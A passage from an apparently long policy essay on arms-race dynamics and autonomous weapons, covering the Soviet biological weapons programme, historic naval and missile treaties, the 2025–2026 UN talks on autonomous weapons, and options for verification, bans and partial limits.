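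The most senior officials may have known that the United States had no such programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before moving to the United States, thought they must have known, because their capable intelligence agencies had found no real evidence of an American effort, according to a passage from his memoir quoted in the New York Review of Books. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never located an American site for such work between 1971 and 1992, and the programme continued regardless. If it had depended on the forecast, two decades without evidence should have weakened support for it. Alternatively, officials may have taken the lack of evidence as a sign of American secrecy, as Americans had done with the German bomb.

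Zilinskas also describes people who gained from the forecast. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, where the Soviet Union was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported a false theory of heredity. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side since 1954, faced colleagues who thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. The claim that Americans were secretly developing genetic weapons was useful to both men. Many of the former weapons scientists also named China as a likely target, and American restraint did not reduce that motive.

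The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that they could not definitively determine why the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons. The documents that would settle the question are still secret.

No race followed. The United States did not restart its programme when a Soviet laboratory director defected in October 1989 and revealed the extent of the Soviet work. The prediction that Americans would go on developing the weapons may have helped expand an enormous Soviet programme, but it did not come true.

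Earlier American work did influence what the Soviet programme contained. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the United States to give up biological weapons, asked in PBS's *Plague War*, "Why pioneer it for other people?" He said many countries would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had not stopped. No one can check that claim, but if he was right, American restraint kept several other countries from developing such programmes even though it did not stop the Soviet Union.

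### Aims, observation and momentum

A forecast about a rival has the least influence on events when the rival wants to take something by force. Hitler's Germany would have rearmed whatever Britain predicted. Russia has similarly had its own reasons to arm since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is a less clear case, because its aim of controlling Taiwan gives it a reason to build autonomous weapons but doesn't determine how many it builds or how soon.

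A forecast also can't provoke a rival that doesn't see its effects. Soviet leaders in the 1960s could learn the size of the American missile force from public statements, and Chinese officers follow American drone programmes just as closely. Restraint is much harder to notice, since a suspicious visitor to a closed weapons laboratory could think its work had moved elsewhere. Restraint over autonomous weapons is about as hard to see, so a government can alarm a rival by announcing a programme but may get little credit for cancelling one.

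The third difference is whether people inside the rival country would keep the programme going without a foreign threat. Soviet missile factories and biologists kept theirs going, and Russia's wartime drone industry probably would too. China has state-owned drone makers, but many of its military's AI purchases were still small experiments in 2023 and 2024. Officials can cancel an experiment much more easily than they can close a factory, so American forecasts probably have more influence on China now than they will once it builds production lines for tens of thousands of drones a year.

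## Can talks, declarations and inspection stop the cycle?

If a government arms because it expects a rival to, it should slow down when it learns the rival is holding back or gets a promise it can check. Governments have tried agreeing to limits on battleships and missile defences. The agreements that lasted covered large objects that took years to build and that foreigners could count. Most autonomous weapons are small, and what makes them autonomous is software. At the United Nations in November 2026, governments could not agree on whether the rules they will spend two years drafting should be binding.

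### Battleships and radars

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany skipped the three large warships it was due to start in 1913, Britain would skip the five it planned in reply. Kaiser Wilhelm II answered privately that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in 1913, and Germany turned it down again.

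The proposal failed because a pause would have preserved Britain's lead. In return for slowing down, Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war, which Britain refused to give. German officials also objected that shipyard workers would lose their jobs and that other navies would go on building. Lack of information was not the obstacle, since German law set out how many ships the navy would start each year and British attachés watched the shipyards. The race slackened without an agreement, because Germany moved money to its army.

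The Washington naval treaty of February 1922 did much better. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. They agreed not to start building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, and foreign officers could estimate their size from outside. During the talks, American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60 percent of the American total, although its negotiators were asking for 70.

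The navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons, some by more than a tenth. An outsider could count cruisers but could not easily detect an extra 1,000 tons on one. Germany later exploited the same weakness in its 1935 agreement with Britain. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

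The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent the reaction to missile defences that McNamara had described. It allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 the limit was cut to one site. Both sides checked compliance by satellite and promised not to hide anything from the other's satellites. A country might make interceptors in secret, but a nationwide defence also needs enormous radars that take years to build, so the treaty restricted where each side could put them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the radar, which had never operated, broke the treaty, and agreed to tear it down.

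Neither Washington nor Moscow built a nationwide missile defence in the 30 years between the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the US withdrawal in 2002. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because the technology was expensive and worked badly. The United States closed its one site in 1976, within months of finishing it. The treaty also did little about offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides kept adding warheads.

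### What the UN talks produced

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. The United States had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years. The resolution includes a warning about "the risk of an emerging arms race", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It also calls on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish a set of elements for an agreement. Such resolutions are not binding, and Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called this one modest.

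A group of government experts finished those elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and rules on who is accountable. All the parties accepted them, including Russia, China and the United States. But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

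The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to launch negotiations on a binding treaty. An Irish-led plan set aside 25 days for the negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's reporting. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that about 100 of the 128 parties supported binding rules. However, the CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

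Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the talks. It then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations talked informally. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes Russia using procedure the same way at an annual meeting two years earlier.

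On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts are to report in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. Stanciuc adds that supporters of a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It goes further than the previous Review Conference, which ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). But because the instrument requires consensus, any one country can still block a treaty in 2028.

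### What the governments want

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that international law already covers these weapons fully, and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions. He or she added that the weapons had advantages under the laws of war and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. In the same statement, Russia promised to work constructively on a new mandate, but diplomats later told The Guardian that Russia had been filibustering. Even in the model where talk can prevent a race, states that would arm whatever others did also send friendly messages.

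American officials also think existing law is enough and prefer to leave controls to each country. At the conference they proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). But diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise. In the United Nations' transcript of the September meeting's opening day, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the American delegate praises the experts' report and asks for a mandate that builds on it.

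China told the same meeting that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies, as long as they balanced security against humanitarian concerns. It was also among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). This commits China to less than it seems to, because in 2018 it proposed banning only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development, and defined them as weapons that kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started. Hardly any military commander would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would not restrict Chinese swarm programmes.

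The same report lists Ukraine among the countries open to a protocol, which is surprising for a country that depends heavily on drones. The report does not explain why, but one possible reason is that a rule requiring human judgement would still allow last-mile guidance, since a pilot picks the target. Ukraine would also gain if Russia had to follow the rule.

Support for a treaty is also weaker than the number of countries suggests. In October, France and Germany joined 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate. But at the conference, France wanted a document with both binding and optional parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules.

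Many of the supporters' reasons have nothing to do with a race. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that an arms race is speeding up the spread of the weapons, but it also objects that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike. Its legal adviser told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. Someone who holds this view would want a ban even if only one country had the weapons. Austria worried that each government would otherwise interpret the law in its own way.

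### What an inspector could check

A treaty on autonomous weapons needs something like the big radar, a part that is slow to build and hard to hide. Drones have no obvious part like that, because their owners could load different software the day after an inspection. Few governments would hand over the code anyway, since an enemy who read it could work out how to fool the weapon.

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in the 1970s, because satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them. They solved it in the SALT II agreement of 1979 by counting every missile of a type as having several warheads once a country had tested that type with them. A limit on the number of autonomous weapons could likewise count every drone of a type once a country had tested that type attacking by itself.

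Tests of targeting software are harder to detect than missile tests because a company can run them in a simulator or on video from an ordinary flight. The rule would also cover millions of cheap drones steered by human pilots. It would work better for large machines, such as uncrewed ships and the jet drones that fly alongside fighters, because these need docks or runways and armed forces buy far fewer of them.

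Some governments would rather limit what the weapons may attack. At the September meeting, Sri Lanka asked for a ban on systems that target people directly, which the Red Cross has also proposed. Armies could then keep weapons that attack missiles, radars or tanks. Inspectors could not confirm compliance in advance, because a program that recognises tanks needs only new training data to recognise soldiers. Wreckage, video and witnesses would reveal violations once a war had begun. The ban would therefore do more to protect people during a war than to reassure a rival beforehand.

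Inspectors could check records of human control more rigorously. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons store evidence of the human decision behind each attack, sealed so that no one can alter it later without detection. A computer can calculate a short code from the file that holds the sensor images, the operator's command and the time. The state gives a treaty body only this code, which reveals nothing about the attack. If inspectors later ask about that attack, the state hands over the file and they recalculate the code, which will differ from the original if the file has been changed.

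Inspectors could check a random sample of attacks instead of every one. If one attack in ten had no human decision behind it, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such attack 88 percent of the time, whether the army had carried out a thousand attacks or a million. But the state would have to list all its attacks honestly, and a record can't show whether the operator thought about the decision or just pressed a button. Inspection is again weakest in peacetime, because a drone stored in a warehouse has no attack records that would show what it can do, although inspectors could ask for records from exercises.

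Advance notice of tests would be easier to arrange. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile. Similar notice of a large swarm trial could stop the other side from mistaking it for an attack. But it would also reveal to the rival that the swarm exists, which might lead an undecided government to build its own.

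### The 2023 declaration and rules of behaviour

The United States launched a voluntary alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Governments that endorse it promise to follow international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their working lives, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The promises are not binding, no one checks whether governments keep them, and they don't limit how many weapons a country has.

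These promises are better suited to Scharre's worry about rushed testing, because an army that believed its rival tested thoroughly would have less reason to rush. But foreigners can't see the tests and have to judge by what officials say. Hegseth's "speed wins" strategy gave them a good reason to doubt the American promise.

Countries can observe how each other's autonomous systems behave more easily than they can inspect the software. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one that the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972 to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It might set rules for how an uncrewed ship behaves near a foreign one, and each navy could see whether the other's ships followed them without knowing anything about the code. An agreement like this might prevent an accident from becoming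 a war, but both countries could keep building autonomous weapons as fast as before.

Leaders have also discussed human control directly. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian report, the United States said President Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Review Conference. The United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

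### Do cheaters gain?

Opponents of a treaty argue that a state could sign, build the weapons in secret and gain a lead over the states that complied. The American AI commission expected Russia and China to do this.

How serious the problem is depends on which game the states are playing. In the earlier stag hunt, a state that cheats on an honest rival ends up 3.5 worse off, because building the weapon lowers its payoff by 4 and being the only one to have it adds just 0.5. Its only reason to cheat is fear that the rival is cheating too. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, as long as they catch enough that finding none lowers the state's suspicion below its tipping belief of about 30 percent.

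| Suspicion before inspection that the rival is cheating | Share of cheating that inspectors must be able to detect |
|---|---|
| 35% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Even poor inspection can be enough to stop the cycle between moderately suspicious states. This assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and inspection doesn't help if the rival is certain to build the weapons.

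In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does gain by cheating undetected. If having the weapon alone is worth 6 instead of 0.5, the gain is 2, but the cheater loses 4 if the other side finds out and builds too. On average, then, cheating leaves a state worse off as long as inspectors detect more than a third of it and the other side can respond quickly. Research and spare factories make a quick response possible, so hedging can help to enforce a treaty, but they also make it easier for a cheater to build many weapons before anyone notices.

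The reply to the objection therefore applies well to rivals at peace that have time to respond, but poorly to a country that could lose a war within weeks. It also depends on at least some inspection, which the biological weapons convention lacked when the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme.

### A ban, partial limits or restraint

A complete ban would do the most to curb a race, but it would also need the most trust. A ban can work without inspectors if the weapon isn't very useful. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and no country has since made them a normal part of its arsenal. Self-guiding drones have already proved useful in Ukraine, so armies would give up much more by accepting a ban on them.

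Supporters of a ban could negotiate one without Russia and the United States. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after consensus talks in the CCW had disappointed them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told The Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

The landmine treaty probably influenced even countries that stayed out. The United States never joined, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades, though it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared Russia. The same countries would probably be the first to leave a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia had not signed.

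Partial limits have a better chance of agreement, since all 128 parties have already accepted the principle of human judgement and control. They would also let states keep automatic defences against missiles and drones, where the case for autonomy is most convincing. Their weakness is that states may shift spending to weapons the treaty doesn't limit, as they did with cruisers in the 1920s. If a treaty limits large uncrewed aircraft, for example, states may spend the money on small ones.

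A country can limit its weapons without an agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts, without a treaty or inspections. Both leaders had their own reasons to make these cuts, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither wanted its warheads scattered among new countries.

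A government is unlikely to give up a useful drone because of that example, but it could hold back in other ways without giving up much. It might delay fielding weapons that choose human targets while continuing research and buying defences. Rivals could not verify much of this, but they would notice the public parts, such as spending plans and testing rules. The Pentagon could show such restraint in its pending revision of the directive on autonomous weapons by continuing to require tests. That would give foreign officials some evidence against the belief that the United States is rushing, whereas dropping the requirement would give them a reason to rush too.
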